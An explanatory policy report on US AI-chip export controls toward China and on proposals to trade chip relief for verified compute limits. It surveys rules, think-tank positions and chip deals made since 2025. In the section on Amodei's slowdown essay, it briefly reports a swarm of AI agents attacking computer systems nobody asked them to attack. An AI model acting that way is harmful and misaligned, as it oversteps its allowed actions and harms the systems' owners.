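# Trading AI Chip Export Relief for Verified Compute Limits in a US–China Deal

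## Chips, compute and the export controls now in force

The United States restricts China's access to the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, to the memory and machinery used to make them, and, since November 2026, to computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A deal could ease some of these restrictions in return for limits on AI computing that the other side could check. As of early December 2026, the two governments have not made such a deal.

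### Why compute matters

"Compute" is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Analysts measure it by counting chips, weighted by performance, or by counting the operations the chips perform.

Developers train an AI model by feeding it a very large body of text, images or other data and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. In later stages, they give it tasks and reinforce what works. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip is a processor built to do many of these multiplications at once. The same chip can usually do both.

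As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The H100, an AI chip launched by the American company Nvidia in 2022, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in a large training run. At that rate, training the model would take 1,000 chips nearly six months.

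Since about 2020, researchers have found that models improve fairly predictably as developers spend more compute on training them, provided the data grows too. More compute for inference also helps, because a model can work longer on a hard problem and a company can serve more users or run more automated agents. Capability also depends on algorithms and data. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations, and a good dataset can make up for some missing chips. Governments have focused on chips in large part because they are physical objects that a handful of companies make and that officials can, at least in principle, count, while algorithms and data are easy to copy.

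### From design to data centre

Nvidia and AMD are the main American designers of AI chips, and Huawei, with its Ascend series, is the best known Chinese one. The US government restricts sales to China of finished chips above a set performance level and of some software for designing advanced chips.

The tools that factories use to make chips come mainly from American, Dutch and Japanese companies. The most demanding are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. US export controls cover many other tools bound for advanced Chinese factories.

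Most chip designers own no factory and instead hire a foundry, or contract manufacturer. The leading foundry is TSMC of Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's chips. The United States also restricts foundry access, meaning a Chinese designer's ability to have its AI chips made by TSMC or a similar company. It can apply this restriction to a Taiwanese factory under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods that foreign companies produce with American technology or equipment. Practically every advanced chip factory outside China depends on some American technology or equipment.

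The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside it and supplies data quickly. During inference, a chip has to read a model's parameters repeatedly to generate output, so slow memory can leave a fast processor idle. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, dominate the supply, and US rules restrict their sales to China. A packaging company (or the foundry itself) then joins the processor and memory into one unit. Since 2025, packagers have had to help screen out restricted Chinese orders.

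At the end of the chain, a data centre links thousands of these units into a single system. Chinese companies could lawfully rent time on such systems abroad until the November 2026 rule.

### The controls of 2022 to 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia and AMD notices limiting some of their exports, and on 7 October it issued general rules. *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes new controls on advanced chips, computers containing them, and components for supercomputers and chip production, as well as a wider foreign direct product rule. BIS also restricted what American citizens and companies could do to support advanced chipmaking in China.

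The 2022 test for a chip combined its speed with its data transfer rate to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that kept most of the speed but had a lower transfer rate. In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer rate from the test. According to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023), by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the new package kept the China-wide licence requirement and closed loopholes, and its chip rules took effect on 17 November.

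The revised test is based on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The strictest control applies to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. A second measure, performance per unit of chip area, covers smaller chips that a buyer might otherwise combine in bulk.

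The 2023 rules also applied to Chinese companies abroad. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates that, since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is located. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing firm, for example, could no longer buy the chips unless the exporter had a licence, but it could still rent them.

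In December 2024 BIS expanded its export rules, which had mainly kept finished chips out of China, to limit China's ability to make its own. It controlled exports of HBM and 24 more types of chipmaking tool, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that suppliers may not serve without a licence.

### How a licence works

Almost all of these controls require a licence rather than ban exports outright. An exporter applies to BIS, stating the item, quantity, buyer and intended use. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, then approves the application, with or without conditions, or refuses it.

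The policy officials use to review licence applications matters most, because it can greatly change how many chips get through under the same licence requirement. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal and the applicant has to show why its sale deserves an exception, which for a commercial seller is close to a ban. Under case-by-case review, officials have no default answer and weigh the particular buyer, product and use.

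BIS can change how it reviews licence applications by publishing a rule. In January 2026 it did so for certain chips bound for China and Macau, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for exports of Nvidia's H200. The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026), require a laboratory independent of the exporter to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The recipient has to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and the applicant has to list remote users from China and several other countries. The volume is capped at half of what the seller ships to American customers. A licence can therefore already tie access to a numerical limit and some inspection, but the limit applies to one company's sales rather than China's total compute.

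### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Renting chips had stayed legal because of how BIS interpreted the word "export". The law firm Wiley traces this interpretation to a January 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, in which BIS said that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations because nothing crossed a border (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on chips in Singapore that nobody could lawfully have sold to it.

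On 19 November 2026 BIS published an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipment, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had drafted it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

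The rule covers the supply of chips and does not regulate the rental contract itself. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to a covered company. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The rule applies wherever the data centre is located. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by declining to ask. BIS expects suppliers to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, as Johnson (2026) noted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions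 on sale of AI chips abroad*.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, which equals about 760 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's later B200s. Training the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take 760 H100s about seven and a half months. The threshold is low by the standards of leading developers. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 above 10²⁶ operations, which would take the same cluster more than ten years.

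The test applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Apart from an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, it measures how much capacity customers get, regardless of use. It probably restricts training more than answering users' questions, because a large training run needs its chips in constant communication, while a company can answer questions from many small, separate sites, each below the threshold. In a passage that Johnson quotes, BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from countries of concern training advanced "SI" models ("super intelligence" is the rule's term for AI).

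Two provisions extend the control to hardware already abroad. An operator that begins renting above the threshold to Chinese customers needs a licence for that change of use, even if it had no part in the original sale. The usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply, so building controlled chips into a foreign-made server does not exempt them. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions" under the rule.

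It is disputed how much this changes the law. Wiley read the rule as materially narrowing the old exemption for cloud services without entirely overturning it. Morrison Foerster called BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre arrangements "significant but contestable".

The rule also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted to someone else. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt so long as the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. BIS restored earlier licence requirements for other country groups, which include much of the Middle East and Central Asia. It also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence rules.

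The last major change concerns foundries. In 2024 analysts found silicon from TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although Huawei had been cut off from TSMC for years. In January 2025 BIS responded by requiring foundries and packagers to presume that any chip from an advanced production process is a restricted AI chip unless there is good reason to think otherwise. An order from an approved or authorised designer counts as good reason. For other designers, the manufacturer could rebut the presumption, mainly by confirming that the finished chip had too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. The November rule narrows these options, and according to Morrison Foerster, the remaining ones depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. A Chinese designer working through a front company elsewhere in Asia should find it harder to place an order.

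### Relief and compute limits

Relief means any easing of these controls for China, from the approval of one licence to the repeal of a rule. It need not involve changing a rule's text. In May 2025, for example, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, but it did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026. Tightening can be just as quick. Commerce relied on a 2018 statute to skip the usual prior notice and comment for the remote-access rule.

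A compute limit is what the United States would ask for in exchange, and proposals use the term for three different things:

- A training cap sets a maximum number of operations for any single training run.
- A stock cap sets a maximum for the total AI chips a country may hold, weighted by performance.
- A ratio cap fixes one country's compute relative to the other's, for instance at no more than half.

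## Who proposes trading chips for AI limits, and who opposes it

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first official dialogue on AI. According to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent foreign policy experts who asked for the export controls to be lifted. The US side rejected the idea of trading chips for safety, and the meeting made no meaningful progress.

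Americans disagree about why the talks produced nothing. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the mismatch between the delegations. The American technical team, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, faced political officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, argues in a May 2026 Townhall column, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, that the talks failed "because there was no leverage". That is hard to reconcile with the Chinese delegates' requests, since the chip controls were already 19 months old and the delegates evidently wanted them removed. All three accounts are American, and none describes a specific Chinese offer.

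### Chips as a reward for safeguards

Haydn Belfield (2024), a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would use export controls to reward countries for complying with AI safeguards. The agreement is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Article III of that treaty bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to countries that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), its system of reports and inspections. Under Belfield's agreement, a new International AI Agency would write and monitor safeguards for AI. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant.

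A member would have to regulate its AI companies, requiring them to notify the government before their largest training runs, protect their models from theft, report large data centres and share safety test results. The member would also track its advanced chips and accept outside monitoring, which might eventually include inspections. In return, it could keep buying those chips in bulk, which countries outside the agreement could not do. An excluded country could ask to be reassessed once it complied. Belfield expects access to chips to remain an incentive because they go out of date within a few years, so a country could not rely on a stockpile instead of staying in the agreement.

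The agreement would take effect in stages. Chipmakers and large buyers would first record each advanced chip in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. Auditors would then randomly check who held the chips, and manufacturers would later add hardware features such as location verification. Members would not tie access to compliance with the agency's rules until the last stage.

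Belfield's agreement would forbid "excessively risky" training runs but would not set a fixed ceiling on compute. The 10²⁶-operation threshold he discusses triggers scrutiny, and he expects it to rise over time. A country could train a larger model if regulators accepted the risk. The plan would need a training cap or a stock cap to count as a compute limit in the sense used here.

Belfield anticipates several objections. One is that denying chips encourages smuggling and domestic production. He answers that existing controls already do this, and that Chinese self-sufficiency was "years if not decades away". Another is that the agreement would divide the world into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and countries that aren't, a long-standing complaint about the NPT. A third is that China might see the agreement as another hostile act. Belfield replies that existing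 controls cut China off altogether, while his agreement offers "a path for loosening this restriction if assurances can be verified".

That last reply predates a change in US export policy. Belfield finished the text in September 2024 and released it in July 2025. Since January 2026, BIS has considered H200 sales to China case by case, without asking Beijing to limit training or regulate its developers, so a Chinese buyer may now get part of the reward without China joining the agency. Belfield did not expect China to join soon in any case. He thought an agency of US allies was more likely, because of hostility between the two powers, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fear of espionage. His agreement would therefore start without export relief for China, though it could offer it later.

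### Chips as a sweetener

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, comes closer to proposing the trade directly. He supported chip export controls in *The Washington Post* in January 2023. In 2026, after eight days in China on a book tour, he argued in *The New York Times* that the controls had failed. He explained his change of mind to The Wire China, a news magazine, that May.

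Mallaby's argument starts from a danger that chip controls do not address. Chinese developers usually publish their models as "open weights", which anyone can download and run. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Mallaby puts Chinese labs about six months behind. If one of them published an equivalent model, criminals and terrorists would have it too, and no American policy could undo the release. He thinks Beijing also has reason to fear this, because it wants to keep order on its own internet.

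Mallaby therefore wants a joint non-proliferation regime. Each government would review models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and developers would stop publishing open weights. He expects other countries to follow because none has an independent supply of the technology. He calls loosening or removing the chip controls "a trade worth considering" if Beijing needed an inducement, but he would not give them up unilaterally.

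Mallaby would trade the chips mostly for a limit on how companies release models. He mentions bilateral limits on the arms race only as something one could imagine. Even so, he would be asking China for a lot. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that Chinese companies have used open models to spread their technology at home and abroad, and they expect Beijing to see pressure over open models as a backdoor way of restraining its competitiveness.

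Mallaby reports two replies from people he has debated. Jack Goldsmith, a professor at Harvard Law School, doubts the nuclear analogy. Negotiators know what a nuclear weapon is, and a civilian reactor looks quite different from one. But the same AI model can serve harmless and harmful purposes, so negotiators would struggle to define what a treaty forbids. A compute limit avoids part of this problem, because inspectors can count chips or operations without judging what people do with them. However, inspectors couldn't tell from the count whether a permitted model is dangerous.

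The other reply comes from Chris McGuire, Mallaby's colleague at the Council, who worked on the chip controls at the National Security Council. McGuire expects the chip shortage to hurt China more as training runs grow, and more still if American companies make it harder to copy a model's abilities by querying it millions of times, which he calls "distillation". If he is right, the controls are becoming more valuable, and Washington would be trading them away too early. Former officials have also told Mallaby that China would take advantage of any agreement. He answers that the United States made deals with the Soviet Union under Nikita Khrushchev, who had stationed missiles in Cuba.

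Brundage and Werner made a similar case in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), a year before Mallaby. They accepted that the controls had slowed China but thought the controls were "only postponing the inevitable", because China has plenty of skilled engineers and Washington cannot keep computing power from it indefinitely. They urged President Trump to seek an "AI deal" whose commitments each side could check, probably by tracking the use of compute. Their proposal is closer to a verified compute limit than Mallaby's regime is, but they did not offer chips in exchange.

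### Holding the controls until there is a deal

Many supporters of the controls would object to easing them as a goodwill gesture. They reason that China will agree to a joint pause only if the alternative is worse, and the obvious candidate is a race that China is losing. If the United States gave China equal access to compute first, China would be well placed to race and would have little reason to stop. In arms control, countries dismantle weapons under a treaty rather than as a gift before negotiations. Supporters add that the controls have already done their diplomatic damage, and that lifting them now would recover little trust.

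Critics answer that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration adopted or kept the controls to obtain a pause, so Beijing has no reason to see them as an invitation to pause. They add that a deal needs trust as well as leverage, and that trust is scarcer. Lifting the controls, which are a hostile measure, may not fully restore relations, but it would probably build more trust than keeping them.

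The leverage argument is a weaker objection to a trade than it may look, because it concerns when to relax the controls and assumes they are worth something in a negotiation. Mallaby would keep them until there was an agreement, and Belfield would release chips only after a country had complied. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that export controls were among the policies that "preserve optionality", which leaves room for using them in a bargain. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would go further and threaten to throttle China to win a mutual deal.

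Beall's column contains some evidence that the leverage exists. He reports that the Communist Party advisers, AI lab directors and national security strategists he met in China all raised the same complaints about American policy in the same order: export controls, restrictions on remote access, and additions to the Entity List. They then asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. Beall concludes that the pressure is working.

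His report is good evidence that the controls hurt, or at least that Chinese officials want Americans to know they object. It does not show what Beijing would give up to have them lifted. When Beall remarked that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination, a counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," which suggests that Beijing may be hard to persuade on arms control itself.

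Beall would not trade chips for AI limits. He wants a "competition floor", above which the United States would compete without restraint and tighten the export controls. Below it, the two governments would coordinate on weaponised AI and on AI that escapes human control, starting with a sentence in a joint statement and a designated official on each side. He also urges Trump to use American leverage over the inputs China needs. But if the controls are to tighten whatever China does, it is unclear what the United States could get China to do with that leverage. Beall's better argument, which does not depend on chips, is that a shared threat gives both governments a reason to cooperate "even when there is no trust".

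### Talking about risk without trading for it

Singer puts more emphasis on the shared threat. He says that a "chips for safety" deal "ought to be rejected in 2026, just as it was rejected in 2024", and he calls a grand bargain on AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. He argues this only briefly, relying mainly on a change in China since Geneva. The Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. If Chinese institutions now want such tests for their own protection, the United States need not offer chips in exchange. Singer would start with talks on how to test models, with clear limits on what each side reveals.

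MacCarthy and Schonander would rule out bargaining altogether. They want technical experts from both countries to meet regularly about testing and reducing a short list of risks, and neither side's actions would depend on a concession from the other. They write that Washington "should not even be contemplating" an arrangement in which China gets more powerful chips for restraining its open models. They also say the United States should not use the safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. Their precedent is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government thought this sensible for its own reasons and did not make its restraint conditional on the other's.

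Keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons required little sacrifice from either side, so it is not an adequate precedent for a compute limit. A ceiling on training would disadvantage a government that observed it alone, so each has reason to accept one only if the other does. An exchange of best practices is unlikely to produce that mutual commitment. McGuire, who also wants export controls kept out of the AI talks, would go further and seek constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The United States would offer limits on its own AI, rather than chip export relief, in return for China's.

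It is uncertain whether China would negotiate on those terms. Its delegates raised export controls in Geneva, and Beall's contacts raised them first. Mallaby thinks a country subject to such sweeping measures would find it hard not to see them as aggression. But Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI while most of the controls were still in force. China is evidently willing to talk without export relief, though accepting limits without it would be a much larger concession.

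### Amodei's slowdown and Beijing's answer

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September 2026, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because a swarm of AI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Under Amodei's three-step plan, companies would bring in outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with attention to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

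Amodei paired this with a call for tighter controls on China. He urged Washington to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking tools out of China and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He had opposed chip sales for some time. In January, Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) quoted him comparing H200 exports to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

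The size of the American lead connects the two demands. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the argument that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead before Chinese projects would overtake them. A six-month lead would let them spend six months on safety work, and a two-year lead would give them two years. Tighter controls would lengthen the lead. Amodei thought his measures could widen it "significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). He thought Chinese leadership in AI would be a grave danger because Chinese developers would run risks that American companies are trying to prevent and because China could use AI-driven weapons to dominate democracies.

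Under this plan the controls gain time without China's consent. A trade would shorten the American lead by relaxing those controls, and only a limit that China kept could make up for the lost time. Someone who accepts Amodei's reasoning could still favour a trade, but would have to be very confident in the verification.

Beijing rejected the essay within two days. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", in remarks Stan took from the *Global Times*, a state newspaper. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Neither statement, as reported, named a limit that China would accept in return for chips.

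Chinese commentators went into more detail. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy analyst quoted by People's Daily Online, found the essay contradictory because Amodei admits that pacing AI will need China's cooperation, yet wants to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Anthropic was protecting itself from cheaper Chinese competitors. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in the controls, which is a reason to check Amodei's claims but does not make them wrong. Xiang's objection is more serious because it concerns what China would gain. Amodei could reply that a China further behind has more reason to agree to limits. But if coordination begins only after the United States has secured a long lead, Beijing may see joining as accepting defeat.

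Bauschard, an American critic, adds that the lead itself might be dangerous. If Chinese leaders believed the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage, they might try to prevent this by moving against Taiwan or disrupting the American AI effort. Brundage and Werner had raised much the same possibility in 2025.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about aims

Some of these disagreements are about whether denying China chips works. Chhabra, who led the American team in Geneva and later joined Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). In ChinaTalk's interview *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he asked where China would be now if its talented engineers had also had the chips. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe the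 answer. Mallaby looks instead at the six-month gap and sees little benefit. He concedes that the controls slow China "a bit", so he and Chhabra disagree about the size of the effect. McGuire predicts that the effect will grow, which is easier to test. If he is right, the gap between Chinese and American models should widen as training runs get larger.

The controls could also slow China without winning concessions. A student essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), applies three conditions for economic leverage that it takes from William Norris of Texas A&M University. The side applying pressure must need the trade less than its target does, the target must have no ready substitute, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. The essay argues that American tariffs and export controls met none of them. Its evidence on the first two comes largely from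 trade in general, and is weaker for the most advanced AI chips, which China could not easily replace when the controls began. The third condition matters for a compute limit because Salib expects China to refuse any deal that would keep it permanently in second place, and a low ceiling on China alone might do that.

People also dispute whether China shares the concern about AI risk. Mallaby had about 30 conversations during his visit and was surprised by how often people raised safety unprompted. Beall found that many officials understood the common threat. The essay in China Focus reports that Beijing published as many national standards on AI safety between January and June 2025 as it had from 2022 to 2024. Most of this evidence concerns researchers, companies and technical standards. Mallaby's translator warned him that elites were discussing safety but the Communist Party was unwilling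 to do much except accelerate. None of these reports shows that China is willing to cap its own compute, which would go further than worrying about criminals misusing AI.

Better evidence on either point would not settle what the controls are for. If they are meant to reduce the danger from AI, a limit that China verifiably keeps might be worth more than the chips China gets in return. But if they are meant to keep the United States ahead, relief is a loss even when China honours every term, unless the limit itself preserves the American lead. Trump responded to Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", The News International reported. In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American policy as caught between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls. Beijing wants to catch up, and the limits most likely to reassure Washington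 would prevent that.

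## What the United States has traded chip controls for since 2025

Between July 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration eased or suspended chip controls on China four times and got something in return each time: rare earths, a share of Nvidia's sales, and a pause in Chinese retaliation. None of these arrangements limited how much compute China could have or use. AI itself came onto the agenda at the three Trump–Xi meetings of 2026, but the two governments announced no further chip relief there, and Washington tightened the controls just before the third.

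| Date | Relief for China | What the United States got | Condition on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | End of the May 2025 curbs on chip-design software | Licences for Chinese rare earths and magnets | None |
| July–August 2025 | Licences for the H20 | By officials' account, part of the same rare-earth deal; then a promised 15% of revenue | None announced |
| October 2025 | One-year suspension of the affiliates rule | One-year suspension of new rare-earth controls; an end to probes of US chip companies | None |
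| December 2025–January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing of the H200 | 25% of the chips' value | Screening of customers and remote users; no limit on training |
| May 2026 | None announced | Aircraft and farm purchases, new promises on minerals | None |
| September 2026 | No new relief; existing truce extended by two months | Tariff cuts, coal purchases | AI dialogue and incident channel, with no stated link to chips |
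| November 2026 | None; controls tightened | Further tariff and farm talks | Humans to be involved in military AI decisions, with no stated link to chips |

### Design software and the rare-earth talks

Rare earths are metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors, missiles and factory machinery, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, China retaliated against President Trump's tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. American carmakers and defence companies soon ran short.

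The two governments met in Geneva in May and cut their tariffs for 90 days. Washington understood China to have promised to resume rare earth exports, and when shipments came slowly, it accused Beijing of breaking the agreement. Beijing complained that the day after the deal, BIS had warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips might violate US export rules.

In late May BIS told the three main suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, that they needed licences to sell to China. Engineers use this software to lay out and test a chip's circuits before a factory makes it, and Chinese designers had few good substitutes. At about the same time, Washington restricted exports of jet engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. In June, negotiators in London agreed that China would approve rare-earth exports while the United States withdrew its recent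 measures. BIS lifted the software curbs at the start of July.

This was a direct exchange of a chip control for minerals. Washington gave up fairly little, since the software restriction was less than six weeks old and removing it only restored the access Chinese designers had in May. The controls of 2022 to 2024 stayed in place, and nobody reported that the United States had asked China to limit what it did with the chips its engineers designed.

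### The H20 and the 15% share

The H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the 2023 limits, followed a similar path. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip there indefinitely. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In mid-July the company announced that officials had assured it that they would grant licences.

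Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of the deal with China on magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip". But officials had earlier said the H20 was not negotiable, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had met Trump days before the announcement. It's therefore hard to tell whether Washington promised Beijing the H20 in June, or decided on the reversal later under pressure from Nvidia and then counted it as part of the deal.

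Lutnick also argued that selling China one of Nvidia's weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That goal is in tension with a compute limit. A government that wants Chinese companies to build on Nvidia's products has a reason to want them to buy more, and a limit on their total compute would restrict how much they could buy.

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the China versions of their AI chips in return for export licences. Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. Beijing was not a party to the agreement.

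The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 law behind the export controls bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had published no rule implementing the 15% share. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, so there was soon little revenue to share. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and the government's 15% of that would have been less than $8 million.

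Critics in both parties objected that the United States was selling permission in August to export the H20, a chip it had called a danger to national security in April. A payment to the Treasury did not reduce any danger the chip posed. A condition on how Chinese companies used the chips could have addressed part of the objection, but the administration announced none.

### Memory and Blackwell

In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted the controls on high-bandwidth memory eased as part of a trade deal, ahead of a possible meeting between Trump and Xi. More memory would have let Huawei and other Chinese designers complete more of their own AI chips, so China was asking for help with production rather than for finished American products.

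The request is the clearest sign from this period of which controls Beijing would bargain over. But reports of it relied on unnamed sources, and none described a concession that China would make specifically for memory. The published terms of the later agreements include no relief on memory.

In August, Trump said he might allow sales to China of a version of Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation of chips, with 30% to 50% of its performance removed. Reuters reported soon afterwards that Nvidia was working on such a chip, the B30A, with about half the computing power of the company's best Blackwell product. The day before he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, Trump said he expected to discuss Blackwell. After the meeting, he said they had discussed chips but not Blackwell. American newspapers later reported that senior advisers, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had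 persuaded him not to raise it.

A reduced Blackwell would have been a much larger concession than the H20, and its absence from the Busan deal suggests a limit to what the administration would trade for minerals and farm purchases. The reports describe an argument about whether to sell the chip at all, but no proposal to sell it in return for a cap on Chinese AI training.

### The Busan truce

The two presidents did trade away a pair of rules in Busan, both only weeks old. On 29 September 2025, BIS issued its affiliates rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Before that, a listed Chinese firm could often keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. The new rule covered thousands of additional companies at once.

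China responded on 9 October by greatly expanding its rare-earth controls. Foreign manufacturers would have needed Chinese permission to export some products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. Beijing would have reviewed applications case by case where the material was meant for advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. China, rather than the United States, had therefore briefly attached a condition on AI use to its exports.

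Washington then delayed the affiliates rule until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. China suspended its October controls over the same period. It also agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, and to end investigations of US companies in the chip supply chain, Fortune (2025) reported. The White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), went further and said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals.

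That last claim did not hold up. Aaj TV's *White House gets small rare earth win* reported that Beijing's April 2025 controls were still tightly restricting some rare earths more than six months later and had disrupted American aerospace and chip manufacturing. The suspension of the October controls was the firmer part of the bargain because each government could see from the other's published notices that a rule was no longer in force, while the flow of licensed minerals depended on many separate decisions by Chinese officials.

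A compute deal could also use paired suspensions with a common end date, so that chip relief would lapse if the compute limit did. But the Busan swap was unusually easy to design, because each side suspended measures it had only just introduced and neither had to change how its companies developed AI. A Chinese promise to limit the size of training runs would be more like the promise on minerals, but harder to check, since American buyers can at least count the metal shipments that reach them. Even so, the two governments have argued about the minerals promise ever since it was made.

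### The H200

Permission to sell the H200 was the first relief since 2025 that gave China something the older controls had clearly denied it. The H200 has about the same processing speed as the H100, with more and faster memory, and its total processing performance (TPP) is more than six times the H20's. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States. He said that he had informed Xi and that Xi had responded positively. Blackwell chips and their successors stayed off limits.

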